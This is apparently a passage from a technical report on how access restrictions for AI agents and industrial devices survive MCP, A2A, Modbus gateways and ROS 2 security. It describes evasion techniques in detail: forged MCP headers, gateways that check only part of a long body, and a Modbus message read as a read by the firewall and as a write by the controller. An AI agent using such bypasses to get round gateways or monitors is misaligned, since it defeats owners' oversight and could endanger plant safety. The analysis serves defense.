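MCP has no fixed set of actions. Whoever writes a server chooses its tools and their arguments, so the pump's server can offer a tool for reading vibration and none for changing the speed limit. Leaving out any tool that changes settings is the simplest way to write "may not change anything" in MCP. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, also allows a server to show different tools to callers with different credentials. The server could then show a tool for changing settings to a maintenance engineer's agent but not to the inspection agent.

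A tool's schema can also restrict arguments. It could list the maintenance desk as the only valid recipient of a ticket, and the specification requires servers to validate all inputs. Some gateways look only at message headers. The specification partly addresses this by letting a server mark an argument so that the client copies it into a header, where the gateway can check it. This works only for text, whole numbers and true-or-false values, so a single recipient can be copied but a list of recipients or a decimal latitude cannot. MAVLink sends latitudes as whole numbers, in ten-millionths of a degree, and a drone server that adopted this format could make its coordinates visible to the gateway.

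This precision depends on narrow tools. If the pump's server offers one general tool that can write any value to any register, an MCP permission to use that tool is as coarse as a Modbus permission to write.

### Labels that clients should not trust

MCP also has labels, called annotations, with which a server describes how its tools behave. In a March 2026 post, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project explains the four that bear on risk:

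| Label | Question | Assumed if the server gives no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Does the tool leave its environment unmodified? | No |
| Destructive | If it makes changes, can they destroy something, as opposed to only adding? | Yes |
| Idempotent | Can a client safely repeat the call with the same arguments? | No |
| Open-world | Does the tool deal with outside parties? | Yes |

A client typically uses a tool's labels to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. It might run a read-only tool immediately but show a warning before running a destructive one. Many servers ship without labels, and although the defaults for missing labels are cautious, clients vary in how strictly they apply them.

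The weakness of these labels is that servers supply their own, so a server can mark a tool as read-only and delete files with it anyway. During the review of the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use information it could not trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore labels from untrusted servers. As a compromise, the specification defines every label as a hint that clients must treat as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, the documentation for one of the official software kits, extends this caution even to a tool's display title.

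A company that runs its own servers can reasonably trust its own labels, and the project suggests using them with other evidence in a policy engine. For firm guarantees, it recommends network controls or sandboxing, which confines a program to a restricted environment. It treats a new label as a contract if the label is useful only when true, and it recommends placing the guarantee in the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime. Wei and Xiong's signed effect contracts are meant to provide such a guarantee.

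Labels applied in good faith can still mislead, because "read-only" in MCP and "read" in Modbus mean different things. A Modbus read does not change the device's values. An MCP tool is read-only if it does not modify its environment, and the developer of the drone's server has to decide what counts as the environment. One developer may label the photography tool read-only because it returns an image and changes no record, while another would not because the tool makes the drone take off. A client that skips confirmation for read-only tools would ask the technician before the flight only if the tool lacked that label.

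The labels also fit the restriction on the report poorly. A tool that files a ticket adds a record, so it is neither read-only nor destructive, no matter who receives the ticket. Most people would call a web search read-only, but it sends the query to an outsider. The open-world label comes closest to describing recipients, but the project acknowledges that "external" could mean outside the company's network or outside the local machine. Neither meaning distinguishes the maintenance desk from the control room.

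Five proposals for new or related labels were open in March 2026. GitHub and OpenAI wrote one of them, on trust and sensitivity, after running into gaps in production. An interest group is reviewing the proposals, but under its Model Context Protocol charter it can only make recommendations. The project also stresses that a tool's risk depends on the other tools in the session, which a label on a single tool cannot show.

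*Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) proposes a finer vocabulary, in which each tool declares one of three modes. A read has no side effects, a write changes something within the caller's own area, and a commit is irreversible or reaches beyond that area. A commit always requires a preview and may require approval. For example, sending a ticket to the maintenance desk could be a write, while sending one to the pump's supplier could be a commit.

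Pan and Hou also separate a role's permission to use a tool from the set of objects it may use the tool on. For example, a store manager may search for tickets, but only those of the manager's own stores. In the plant, this would let the inspection agent use a measurement tool on pump 3 without letting it measure every pump. They built the scheme into a commercial system with 85 tools. Within one company's system, the people who assign the modes have a reason to get them right. If a stranger's server declared its own mode, a client would have as little reason to believe it as any other hint.

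### Credentials, time and the job in hand

The part of MCP meant to control access is separate from the labels. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a client presents a token that carries scopes, which are short names for permissions such as reading or writing files. Authorization is optional, and the specification defines it only for servers that clients reach over HTTP. A server that runs as a local program takes its credentials from its environment instead.

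Each server's developer chooses the names of its scopes. "Read pumps" could cover the vibration of pump 3 or the full configuration of every pump on the site, and an owner would have to check the server's documentation to find out. Scopes also only grant permission; they cannot forbid an action. If a token lacks the scope for a call, the server should reply with the names of the scopes that would suffice, and a client acting for a user should then request a new token with those scopes added to its old ones. The rule "may not change anything" therefore holds only as long as the technician and the authorization server, which issues the tokens, refuse such requests.

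Tokens do protect the boundary between servers well. A server must reject any token issued for a different server, so the inspection agent cannot use its drone token at the pump.

The closest MCP equivalent to a day-shift limit is a token's expiry time. The authorization server could issue tokens that expire at 14:00, after which the pump's MCP server must reject them. But the client may hold a second credential for getting new tokens, so the authorization server also needs a rule against issuing any at night.

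MCP has no standard way to state the job itself. According to its list of changes, the July 2026 revision removed sessions, and clients should now identify themselves on each request. This identifies the calling software, but not the technician or the task. To connect several calls, a server can issue a handle, a piece of text that the model passes back as an ordinary argument. The pump's server could issue a handle that covers only the inspection of pump 3 and expires when the shift ends. This would express both purpose and time, but only between the agent and that server. To a gateway, the handle would be an unexplained string, and the drone's server would have to devise its own. The specification's guidance also warns that a handle is only a name, so the server should check on every call whether the caller may use it.

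### What agents cannot state to one another

If the inspection agent passes its findings to a scheduling agent over A2A, it can write all four restrictions into the message in plain English, which makes A2A the most expressive protocol in the example. But the restrictions are then part of the task text, and the receiving agent may misread or ignore them. The receiving agent's published card lists its skills and the credentials it requires, and the specification leaves authorization to the receiving side's own rules. A2A defines no field that would require a receiver to follow the day-shift restriction.

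Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, examined a related limit. They asked whether current protocols let a group of agents make decisions under rules, as a committee does. From organizational theory, research on multi-agent systems and corporate standards, they derived six requirements:

- membership, which covers who may join and in what role
- structured deliberation
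- voting
- a record of dissent
- escalation to a human authority
- an audit log that cannot be altered unnoticed and from which others can reconstruct a decision

They then read the specifications of five protocols as they stood in June 2026: MCP, A2A, the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) from IBM Research, the Agent Network Protocol for routing messages between agents, and ERC-8004, a draft standard for registering agents on the Ethereum blockchain. They recorded whether each specification supports each requirement fully, partially or not at all. They counted only what a specification itself defines, not what developers could build on top of it.

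Of the thirty combinations, none had full support, six had partial support and 24 had none. MCP partially supported auditing, because its calls produce structured records. A2A partially supported membership, because agents publish cards that directories can list. ACP partially supported membership and also deliberation, because its messages include proposals, rejections and counteroffers. None of the five protocols supported voting, dissent or human escalation.

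Suppose the owner of pump 3 adds a rule that two agents must agree, and the shift supervisor must approve, before anyone restarts the pump. MCP or A2A could carry the votes and the approval request as ordinary content. But a receiver would have no standard way to recognize a vote, check that there were enough, or refuse to proceed without the supervisor's approval, so each company would have to invent its own method.

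These findings concern group decisions, so they do not show whether a protocol can express a permission for a single action, such as reading a register. A low score on voting is not a defect in a protocol for calling tools. Kang and Diponegoro acknowledge that the "partial" ratings involve judgment and that their requirements derive from Western organizational theory. They rated human escalation absent in MCP because MCP does not define when a decision must go to a person with authority over it. That rating is borderline, since an MCP server can pause a call to ask for human input and the specification recommends that a person be able to refuse any call.

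The study also predates the July revision of MCP. It gave MCP partial credit for auditing, in part because of sessions. The revision no longer has sessions, but it documents a way to attach tracing information to requests. A2A may change faster, since developers can extend it with new data and requirements. Kang and Diponegoro found four official example extensions but none that dealt with governance.

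### Four restrictions in six protocols

In the table below, "expressible" means the restriction can be written in a standard message, schema or permission, though some component must still enforce it. "Elsewhere" means the restriction cannot be written in the protocol, but a component on the path can enforce it using its own information. "Lost" means nothing at that point can enforce it. Most of the losses concern the report. When a controller answers a read, the value carries no mark of who may see it, and the controller cannot control where it goes next. Wei and Xiong's composition theorem implies that the owner must make up for each loss at another point on the route.

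| Protocol | Inspect, change no settings | Day shift only | Drone stays on site | Report only to maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modbus | Elsewhere: gateway with the site's register list (word too coarse) | Elsewhere: gateway's clock (no word) | Does not apply | Lost once the reading leaves the controller (no word) |
| OPC UA | Expressible for each node, if the server supports roles; standard roles vary by product (different meanings) | Elsewhere: a component that closes sessions (no word) | Does not apply | Lost once the reading leaves the server (no word) |
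| IEC 61850 | Expressible in the data model, with a check for each mapping | Elsewhere: gateway's clock (no word) | Does not apply | Lost once the reading leaves the device (no word) |
| MAVLink | Elsewhere: drone server that refuses changes to settings (word too coarse) | Elsewhere: drone server's clock (no word) | Expressible as a fence, but the response depends on the autopilot's settings (different meanings) | Lost once the images leave the drone (no word) |
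| MCP | Elsewhere: server that omits or refuses tools that write ("read-only" has different meanings) | Elsewhere: authorization server that limits tokens to the shift (word too coarse) | Expressible as a range of coordinates; other shapes need a check in the drone server (word too coarse) | Expressible as a list of addresses; lost if the ticket system forwards the report |
| A2A | Elsewhere: receiving agent's own rules (no word) | Elsewhere: receiving agent's own rules (no word) | Elsewhere: receiving agent's drone server (no word) | Elsewhere: receiving agent's own rules; lost if it has none (no word) |

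## When the checkpoint and the receiver read a message differently

A restriction that fits a protocol exactly can still fail if the checkpoint and the receiver interpret a message differently. Suppose a firewall in front of pump 3 passes requests to read values and blocks requests to write them. This enforces "may not change anything" only if the pump's controller also treats every message that the firewall classifies as a read as a read. If the controller carries out one of these messages as a write, it can change a value even though the firewall approved only a read.

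This is a protocol mismatch, where two components give the same message or permission different meanings. Wei and Xiong's composition theorem does not cover it, and extra checkpoints don't help if they misread the message in the same way. For example, two firewalls in a row would both classify the message as a read and pass it on.

Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, described the problem for intrusion detection systems, which watch copies of network traffic for signs of an attack. Such a monitor has to predict what the receiving computer will do with each packet, but the packet alone does not contain enough information to do this. For example, most operating systems discard a packet with a bad checksum, but some older ones may accept it. A computer that has run out of memory discards packets that the monitor has already counted as delivered. An attacker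 can exploit such differences through insertion, in which the monitor accepts data that the receiver rejects, or evasion, in which the monitor misses data that the receiver accepts. Ptacek and Newsham tested four of the most popular products and found all of them vulnerable to both. These monitors also fail open, meaning that traffic continues unwatched if the monitor crashes, whereas a good firewall that crashes blocks all traffic.

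Unlike such a monitor, a gateway sits on the path and can refuse a doubtful message. But it also changes messages as they pass, so it can create a mismatch.

### Five gateways between two forms of Modbus

In *Lost in Translation* (2020), Balduzzi, Bongiorni and colleagues reported testing five industrial gateways for the security company Trend Micro. The gateways cost between $200 and $650 and came from manufacturers in Taiwan, France and the United States. All five translate between Modbus TCP, which runs on Ethernet and similar networks, and Modbus RTU, which runs on serial lines. The gateway in front of pump 3 does the same.

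Modbus TCP and Modbus RTU carry the same request in different wrappers. Modbus TCP adds a header that includes the message's length, while Modbus RTU adds a checksum at the end. A poorly designed gateway can therefore swap one wrapper for the other without checking the request inside.

Three of the gateways translate each message as it arrives. The other two are data stations, which keep their own copy of the controllers' values in memory. An engineer fills in a mapping table that links each position in this memory to a command for a particular device.

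The manufacturers do not publish how their gateways work, so the researchers compared the traffic going in with the traffic coming out. A program called a fuzzer generated test messages, including deliberately malformed ones. A simulator replaced the controller, because gateways often behave incorrectly with nothing connected to them. The researchers recorded the messages on both sides and used an analysis program to look for any that the gateway had dropped or altered. A switched power supply restarted gateways that stopped responding.

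Pairing the messages was simple for the real-time gateways, which translate in order. Data stations may combine several requests or send them later, so the fuzzer put a semi-random value in each request for the analysis program to look for on the other side. The researchers tested only writes on data stations, because these devices answer reads from their own memory without translating them.

To find out whether the real-time gateways filtered out bad input, the researchers sent them 5,078 malformed Modbus TCP messages and 1,659 malformed Modbus RTU messages. The table in their paper gives the share that each gateway dropped:

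| Gateway | Malformed Modbus TCP dropped | Malformed Modbus RTU dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Nexcom NIO50 | 0.00% | 19.55% |
| Schneider Link 150 | 58.13% | 19.75% |
| Digi One IA | 55.64% | 8.85% |

The paper's text gives different figures for the Link 150 than its table does, over 30% for Modbus TCP and over 20% for Modbus RTU. *Industrial Protocol Gateways Under Analysis*, a slide deck by Balduzzi, Lin and colleagues for the Black Hat security conference, gives 32.66% and 23.73%, which fit the text better than the table's figures do. The numbers may come from separate test runs. In every version, the NIO50 dropped none of the malformed Modbus TCP messages, and no gateway dropped much more than a quarter of the malformed Modbus RTU messages.

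These percentages roughly indicate quality but are a poor measure of risk. Some gateways repaired certain malformed messages instead of dropping them, and those repairs count as failures in a drop rate. A fuzzer also produces errors in proportions that no real plant or attacker would.

### A read that became a write

The researchers looked more closely at the NIO50 and found that it had copied 2,454 messages unchanged from the Ethernet side to the serial line, where only Modbus RTU messages belong. All of them had the wrong length in the header.

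By itself, this fault only clutters the serial line with messages in the wrong format. But some byte sequences are valid in both formats and mean different things in each. The researchers composed a message that was a request for readings in Modbus TCP and an order to switch several outputs in Modbus RTU. The two versions addressed different devices.

They then described how an attacker could use it. The attacker has taken over the historian, the software that records a plant's measurements. The firewall lets the historian read values but not write them. It classifies the message as a read and passes it to the gateway, which forwards it untranslated. The controller then switches off the thermometer and the tachometer, which measures the motor's speed, but leaves the motor running. With those sensors off, operators might not notice if the motor exceeded its safe limits.

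In this case, the firewall and the controller both accept the message, and each interprets it correctly under its own format. Ptacek and Newsham's two terms don't quite fit, because they describe data that one side accepts and the other does not. The firewall's log would also record a read, so an investigator who relied on it would probably dismiss the message that caused the damage. A gateway with this fault appears to work normally, unlike the Ukrainian gateways that attackers disabled in 2015.

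Balduzzi and colleagues reported the fault to Nexcom in February 2020. Nexcom replied that the NIO50 had reached the end of its life and would receive no more updates. As far as the researchers knew, shops were still selling it early that year. They did not test its successor, the NIO51. Trend Micro listed nine types of flaw in the whole study. By August 18, 2020, manufacturers had released patches for three types and were working on patches for two more. They would not patch the other four because they no longer made the products.

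Plant owners can fully fix the problem only by replacing the NIO50 with a different gateway. Until then, a firewall could reject Modbus TCP messages with a wrong length before they reach the gateway. The firewall would have to check the structure of the whole message, because one that checks only the function code would let these messages through.

### Switches and settings in the same memory

One data station, the Moxa MGate 5105, turned a harmless kind of write into a dangerous one, though none of the stations turned reads into writes. The MGate stores switch states and numeric settings in the same memory. Whenever a value in this memory changes, the station sends the command that the mapping table assigns to that position in memory.

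The researchers set up a controller that starts an alarm and emergency cooling above a critical temperature. The mapping table contained one switch, for testing the alarm, and one setting, for the critical temperature. They found that the MGate 5105 accepted requests for switches that did not exist. A request to turn on one of these could alter the memory that held the temperature setting, and the data station then sent the controller a command to change the setting. In the demonstration, the critical temperature rose from 200°C to more than 1,800°C.

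A firewall that lets a program operate switches but not change settings would pass this request, because it is a correctly formatted Modbus request to operate a switch. Only the mapping table shows that the switch does not exist, and the firewall has no copy of the table.

Balduzzi and colleagues fault the data station's design for accepting undefined switches and for not separating switches from settings. The Red Lion DA10D keeps the two in separate memory and does not have the problem. Moxa replied that its product was working as designed. An attacker has to know the mapping table to aim such a request, and the MGate 5105 protects that table with a password. But the researchers found other flaws that exposed the table, one of which Moxa patched in July 2020.

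Even a correct mapping table hides information from a firewall. In the researchers' setup, every request on the Ethernet side was addressed to the data station, which used its table to choose the relay, the motor or the thermometer. A firewall on that side can't use device addresses to enforce a rule such as "the agent may use the thermometer but not the motor", because all the requests have the same address. An engineer could base the rule on positions in the data station's memory, but would have to update it whenever the table changes.

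Counting writes at the checkpoint is unreliable for the same reason. In one test, a single request to write several values became four commands to four devices. If the owner of pump 3 limited an agent to one write an hour, a checkpoint in front of the data station would count one write while the devices received four.

### How far the gateway results reach

The study covers five products and two forms of one protocol, and its tests of malformed messages used a simulator instead of the controller. Balduzzi and colleagues left gateways between different protocols, such as Modbus and Profibus, for later work. A gateway between Modbus TCP and Modbus RTU keeps the request itself the same, but one between unrelated protocols has the harder task of rebuilding it from scratch. Rebuilding the request probably creates more opportunities for mismatches, though the 2020 results do not measure this.

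Later research has focused on other questions. In *Exponential Backoff and its Security Implications for Safety-Critical OT Protocols*, Boeding, Scalise and colleagues (2025) used a gateway between two different protocols, Modbus TCP and DNP3, but studied how a Modbus client that loses its connection waits longer before each new attempt to reconnect, typically up to 64 seconds. In February 2026, the security research group Cisco Talos described six flaws, since patched, in the part of a Socomec gateway that handles Modbus. Neither project shows how often gateways between different protocols change the meaning of a command.

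### One tool name in two places

Software protocols can have mismatches even without translation if a message states the same fact twice. The July 2026 revision of MCP, for example, copies the tool name and the request's method (such as calling a tool) from the body into headers for gateways, but the server acts on the body.

The copies let a gateway enforce rules from a request's headers. Körbächer (2026), in *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28*, gives the example of a security team that wants to allow each customer ten database queries a minute and to forbid queries from test machines in one region. Previously, a gateway had to decrypt each request and search its body to enforce such a rule, and Körbächer reports that in most cases he had seen, nobody wrote the rule at all. InfoQ's *MCP Goes Stateless* notes that the same tools already use headers this way for other web traffic.

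However, the client writes both copies, and the message format doesn't force them to match. *The New MCP Specification*, written by Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri for the network company Akamai before the revision's final release, warned that attackers could send conflicting values. A gateway and a server would then interpret the same request differently, which could let an attacker bypass controls or hide an action from monitoring. At pump 3, the header might name the tool that reads vibration while the body names one that changes the speed limit. A gateway that checks only headers would approve the request as a vibration reading, and the server would change the speed limit.

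The Model Context Protocol specification *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires any server that processes a request's body to reject the request if a header is missing or does not match the body. The stated reason is that different components might otherwise rely on different sources of truth. The rule also covers tool arguments that a server has asked clients to copy into headers.

Headers can hold only a limited set of characters, so clients encode other text before copying it into a header. A server has to decode the text before comparing it with the original, or it would reject legitimate requests. Gateways have to decode it too. Körbächer points out that a rule about a region named São Paulo would otherwise never match, and the gateway would give no sign that the rule wasn't working.

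If the header and body match, that shows only that the client was consistent. According to Model Context Protocol's accepted proposal for the headers, a language model or a malicious client may have influenced the values. Gateways and servers therefore must not trust these values when making security decisions. If a header names a customer, for example, some component still has to check whether the user may access that customer's data.

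The rule also leaves the comparison to components that read the body. A gateway that reads only headers depends on the server behind it to make the check, and the owner may not know whether every server does. Posta (2026), in *MCP goes stateless with headers. Do you need an MCP-native data plane?*, argues that gateways should parse the body and compare it with the headers before forwarding anything. He showed this with agentgateway, an open-source gateway, which refused mismatched requests before they reached a server. Posta was writing on the project's own blog, so he had an interest in the conclusion, but his reasoning holds for any gateway, because a server that skips the check can't undo the gateway's decision if the gateway has already made the comparison.

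Tigera, another vendor, argues in *The New MCP Headers Are a Gift to Gateways* that a gateway can safely refuse a request because of its header. If the header is false, the server should reject the request anyway, so an honest client loses nothing. But the gateway needs to read the body before allowing a sensitive action, to confirm the tool's name and check the arguments. A gateway that acts on headers alone should also refuse clients on older MCP versions, which do not require headers to match the body.

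Neither Posta nor Zavodchik and colleagues report such an attack on a live MCP system. Their evidence, a demonstration and an analysis of the specification, is enough to justify the check but does not show how many servers omit it.

### Gateways that check part of a request

Reading the body solves the header problem only if the gateway reads all of it. Very long messages use up memory and cause delays, so many gateways limit how much they hold for inspection. Guan (2026) found in *Enterprise MCP gateway security in practice with agentgateway* that versions of agentgateway before 1.4.0 applied policies to only the first part of a long body, with nothing to indicate that the rest was missing, and then forwarded the whole body.

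Suppose the owner of pump 3 had a rule to refuse any ticket that mentions the supplier's address. The gateway would have refused a short ticket containing the address, but it would have let through a long inspection report with the address near the end, because it would have examined only the harmless opening.

Version 1.4.0 makes the body available to a policy only if the gateway holds all of it. Otherwise, any rule that refers to the body fails to produce an answer. A separate field contains the start of the body for rules that need only that part, such as one that checks the file-type marker at the start of a file.

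Even after this change, the gateway does not always fail closed. A deny rule takes effect only when its condition is true, so if the gateway cannot evaluate the condition, the request goes through. The project's documentation therefore recommends writing such rules as permissions or requirements. For example, "refuse tickets that mention the supplier" becomes "pass only tickets whose recipients are all in the maintenance department". The two rules may look equivalent to the person who writes them, but the first lets through a ticket that is too long to check, while the second blocks it.

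Guan found another mismatch in agentgateway, this time over a request's destination. Older versions of MCP let a client continue an earlier session with a server. Before version 1.4.0, agentgateway applied the policy for the address in the current request but sent the request over the session's existing connection. A client could therefore open a session with a restricted server, continue it through an address with a looser policy, and have its requests to the restricted server checked against the looser policy. The project rated the flaw's severity 8.1 out of 10. The gateway now records which server each session belongs to and rejects a request that selects a different one.

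Some gateways also translate MCP calls into ordinary web requests, so that agents can use services that predate MCP. Guan reports that a researcher known as spacewander tested four of these gateways: Higress, agentgateway, LiteLLM and Unla. In all four, the arguments of a tool call could alter parts of the web request they should not have controlled, including its path and headers. A checkpoint could therefore have approved the tool and its arguments without checking the request that the service actually received. The four projects used different programming languages and web software, which suggests that the mistake is easy to make. Agentgateway fixed this by encoding path and query values so that they stay in their own fields, and by accepting only headers that the service's description declares.

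This fault is more like the one in the NIO50 than the header problem is, because the gateway itself produces the second meaning. Once the gateway has sent the altered request, the service cannot tell which parts the agent supplied and which the gateway intended.

### Signed permissions that robots misjudged

Two components can also disagree about a permission. If a wheeled robot rather than a drone inspected pump 3, its owner could secure it with SROS2, a set of security tools for ROS 2. SROS2 relies on the security features of DDS, the messaging standard beneath ROS 2. Each program on the robot has a certificate that identifies it and a permission file that lists the channels it may use. An authority the owner trusts signs the file, and the DDS software has to verify the signature before accepting the permissions.

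Some DDS products verified these signatures incorrectly because they misused a function of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, according to *CVE-2023-24012 Detail* (2025) in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). An attacker could create a malicious program with valid certificates and take full control of a DDS system that its owner believed to be secure. The database published the entry only in January 2025, despite the 2023 in its number. CVELogic lists the flaw separately for OpenDDS (*CVE-2023-24012*, 2025), Cyclone DDS (*CVE-2023-24011*, 2025) and Fast DDS (*CVE-2023-24010*, 2025).

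In this case, the owner's policy was correct and the permission file could express it, but the products' rules for what counts as a validly signed file differed from those in the DDS standard. Allowing the robot to send pictures but not to publish commands for the pump would have given the owner little protection, since an attacker could have supplied a file with different permissions.

In a later, milder flaw, Fast DDS checked the signature on a permission file but not whether the signing authority's own certificate had expired, so it treated an expired authority as valid. An entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes the impact as low and lists corrected versions. Both flaws show that verifying a signed file takes several separate checks, including who signed it and whether that signer still had the authority to do so.

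### Comparing the remedies

Three remedies recur in these cases. A component can reject malformed messages, a checkpoint can examine exactly what the receiver will carry out, and a checkpoint can fail closed. Their causes suggest which remedies would have stopped each of the main flaws:

| Flaw | Reject malformed messages | Check what the receiver will carry out | Fail closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modbus gateway forwards a message untranslated | Yes | Yes, with a check on the serial side | Only if the gateway detects that it has not translated the message |
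| Data station lets a switch request change a setting | No, because the request follows the format | Yes, with a check after the mapping table | No, because no check fails |
| MCP header and body disagree | Yes, if a mismatch counts as malformed | Yes, with a check of the body | No, unless a header is missing |
| Policy covers only part of a body | No, because the message is valid | Yes, with a check of the whole body | Yes |
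| DDS product accepts a wrongly signed file | No, because the faulty check decides what is valid | No, because the product acts on the file it checked | No, because the check appears to succeed |

Rejecting malformed messages is the simplest remedy and needs no knowledge of the policy. It works better than repairing them, because different repairs can produce different commands from the same input. Some gateways in the Trend Micro study repaired messages with a wrong length, either by shortening the message to fit the stated length or by correcting the stated length to fit the message. If a firewall assumed one repair and the gateway made the other, they would again read the message differently. However, an old device that departs slightly from the specification may stop working under strict rejection.

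Checking what the receiver will carry out covers the most cases, but it cannot be done in one place, because only the host has the technician's request and only the serial line behind the gateway carries the final command for pump 3. The plant therefore needs a check at each end, and the one on the serial line can be very simple. It could pass the few reads that an inspection requires and refuse everything else, even if the firewall had allowed it. Balduzzi and colleagues likewise advise against relying on a single point of control such as an industrial firewall. Here, the second checkpoint must also come after the translation.

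A software gateway can do something similar by building a new request from the fields it has checked and sending that instead of the original. The new request leaves out any conflicting copy and anything the gateway did not check. This works only if the gateway writes the new request correctly, which the four gateways that spacewander tested did not do.

None of the three remedies would have stopped the DDS flaw, because the products implemented the right check incorrectly. The most direct protection is testing with input that should fail, since tests with only correct files would have passed despite the flaw. A developer who tried files signed by the wrong authority, or by an expired one, would have seen the software accept them.

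Failing closed matters most when a checkpoint can detect that it lacks information, as with a body too long to inspect. But a fault in the checkpoint then also stops legitimate work. For an inspection agent, that usually means a late report. An operator who needs to shut down pump 3 in an emergency can't wait for a gateway to recover, so the emergency stop should have a separate route that the agent cannot use.

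## When a bridge drops who is asking and what they may do

A request can reach pump 3 with its meaning intact and still cause a change the owner forbade. Suppose the pump uses the secure form of Modbus, and the gateway's certificate gives it a role that may read values and change settings. The inspection agent may only read values. If the agent asks for a new speed limit anyway, the gateway translates the request correctly but doesn't pass on the agent's identity or limits. The controller therefore applies the gateway's permissions and accepts the request.

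A bridge is software that copies messages between two systems so that each can use the other's. It usually serves many programs, so its permissions have to cover everything any of them needs. If the receiving system can identify only the bridge, and the bridge does no checking of its own, the least trusted program on the sending side gets the same permissions as the most trusted.

### The confused deputy

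Security engineers call the gateway in this example a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own authority on someone else's behalf. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare had also given the compiler permission to write files in a directory where it saved statistics on language use, and that directory held the company's billing records. When a customer named the billing file as the place for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the records.

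The operating system checked permissions, and the compiler had the permission it used. In Hardy's account, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources. It was supposed to use the customer's authority for the debugging file and its own for the statistics, but it couldn't specify to the operating system which one applied. The code for the debugging file was originally correct, but it became a security hole when Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission.

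Hardy considers several fixes. Forbidding the compiler to write debugging output to that directory would block people with a legitimate reason to write there, and forbidding only the billing file by name would leave other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy proposes using a capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to use it. (Wei and Xiong's capability set is instead a list of permitted effects.) A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer without access to the billing records would have no capability for them.

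At pump 3, this would mean that the agent's request carries its authority and the gateway uses that authority instead of its own. Modbus has no field for that authority, so the controller can't check the agent's permissions. The gateway has to check them before it translates the request.

### From a robot policy to signed permission files

ROS 2 can give each program on a robot its own permissions, so it starts from a better position than Modbus. If a wheeled robot inspected pump 3, its owner might want the camera program to publish pictures and do nothing else. By default, DDS lets any program join the system and exchange messages without authentication. Mayoral-Vilches, White and colleagues (2022), in *SROS2*, describe how the SROS2 tools turn a policy into something that DDS can enforce:

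1. A tool inspects the running robot and lists its programs, along with the topics that each one publishes to or receives from. Topics are the named channels that carry messages in ROS.
2. The tool writes the list as a policy in ROS terms, which the owner can edit.
3. SROS2 converts the policy into DDS permission files. A separate governance file sets rules for the whole system, such as whether programs without certificates may join.
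4. One authority signs the programs' certificates, and another signs the permission files.

The first step can miss brief events, such as a single request to another program, because the tool only takes a snapshot. Owners therefore run the robot with the policy switched on, look for refusals in the logs and add the missing permissions. The resulting policy lets the robot work, but it starts from what the programs happened to do. If the camera program was already publishing commands to the wheels, the tool would record that as a permission, and the owner would have to notice and remove it.

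Some programs also have names that change while the robot runs. For these, an owner can put wildcards in the permissions, which Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues regard as a usable compromise. A wildcard also admits any future program or topic whose name matches the pattern.

The certificates and permission files belong to an enclave, which several programs can share. Programs in the same process must share an enclave. If a developer combines the camera program and the driving program in one process, DDS cannot give them different permissions, so the camera program is also allowed to drive the robot. In a case study on TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues suggest one enclave for the closely connected navigation programs, separate from those for perception and control. They admit that users have little guidance on how to divide programs among enclaves.

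### What a topic permission leaves out

*Investigating Security Threats in Multi-Tenant ROS 2 Systems* (Xia, Gao and Shi, 2025), a paper for the robotics conference ICRA, examines what a malicious program could do on a robot system that it shares with others. To see how common such sharing is, the researchers collected 54 open-source ROS 2 projects from GitHub and found that 45 used packages from outside developers, including for key functions such as planning. The figure doesn't show how much of that code is malicious.

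SROS2 grants permissions for whole topics, so a program that may publish to a topic can put any content on it. Receivers have no reliable way to tell which program sent a message. Xia and colleagues demonstrated this with Autoware, an open-source package for self-driving vehicles, in which several programs share one topic for positions. A malicious program with access to that topic published false positions under another program's label, and the vehicle's estimated location moved far from its true one. The owner could not have prevented this by allowing only the localization program to report the vehicle's location, because SROS2 cannot grant permission for only part of a topic.

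Information can also leak from a protected topic through a program that is allowed to read it. In Autoware, detailed error data appeared on a second topic meant for display, where a program barred from the protected topic could read it. Each permission was valid on its own, as in Gong and Qian's example of the merged companies.

Security files are also not firmly tied to a particular program. An enclave accepts any program with a suitable name, so a program that gets a copy of another's files can use that program's permissions, and copied files are difficult to withdraw. Xia and colleagues also found that a restricted program could start a new one that did not inherit its restrictions. They tested this in a simulated office with two robots and two doors. The delivery robot could open the doors to private rooms, while the cleaning robot had to stay in public areas. Malicious software on the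 cleaning robot operated a door, and they also got past SROS2 in a similar experiment. The owner's policy was right and the permission files expressed it, but the files did not restrict the malicious software.

### The unprotected side of the ROS 1 bridge

Many projects still use software for ROS 1, the first generation of the system, which has no access control, so any program can read or publish to any topic, or shut down another program. The ROS 1 bridge lets this software work with ROS 2. It runs one program on each side, looks for topics with the same name in both systems, and copies messages between them.

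To copy messages from ROS 1 into a ROS 2 system protected by SROS2, the bridge needs permission for every protected topic it copies. ROS 2 then receives each message from an authorized program, regardless of who sent it in ROS 1. The bridge is a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, except that nobody needs to trick it, because it copies messages without checking whether the original sender would have had permission in ROS 2.

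Xia and colleagues tested the bridge with a demonstration camera application, using the ROS 1 release Noetic, the ROS 2 release Rolling and Fast DDS. A camera driver in ROS 2 published images, and a viewer in ROS 1 displayed them to the robot's owner, who could send back a command to flip the picture. The malicious program ran in ROS 2 on another robot, and SROS2 denied it access to the protected topics.

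However, nothing kept that program out of ROS 1. Through ROS 1, it flipped the picture and received the camera's images, though it had no permission to do either in ROS 2. It also shut down the viewer. Doing so did not require the bridge, because ROS 1 had no protection to get around.

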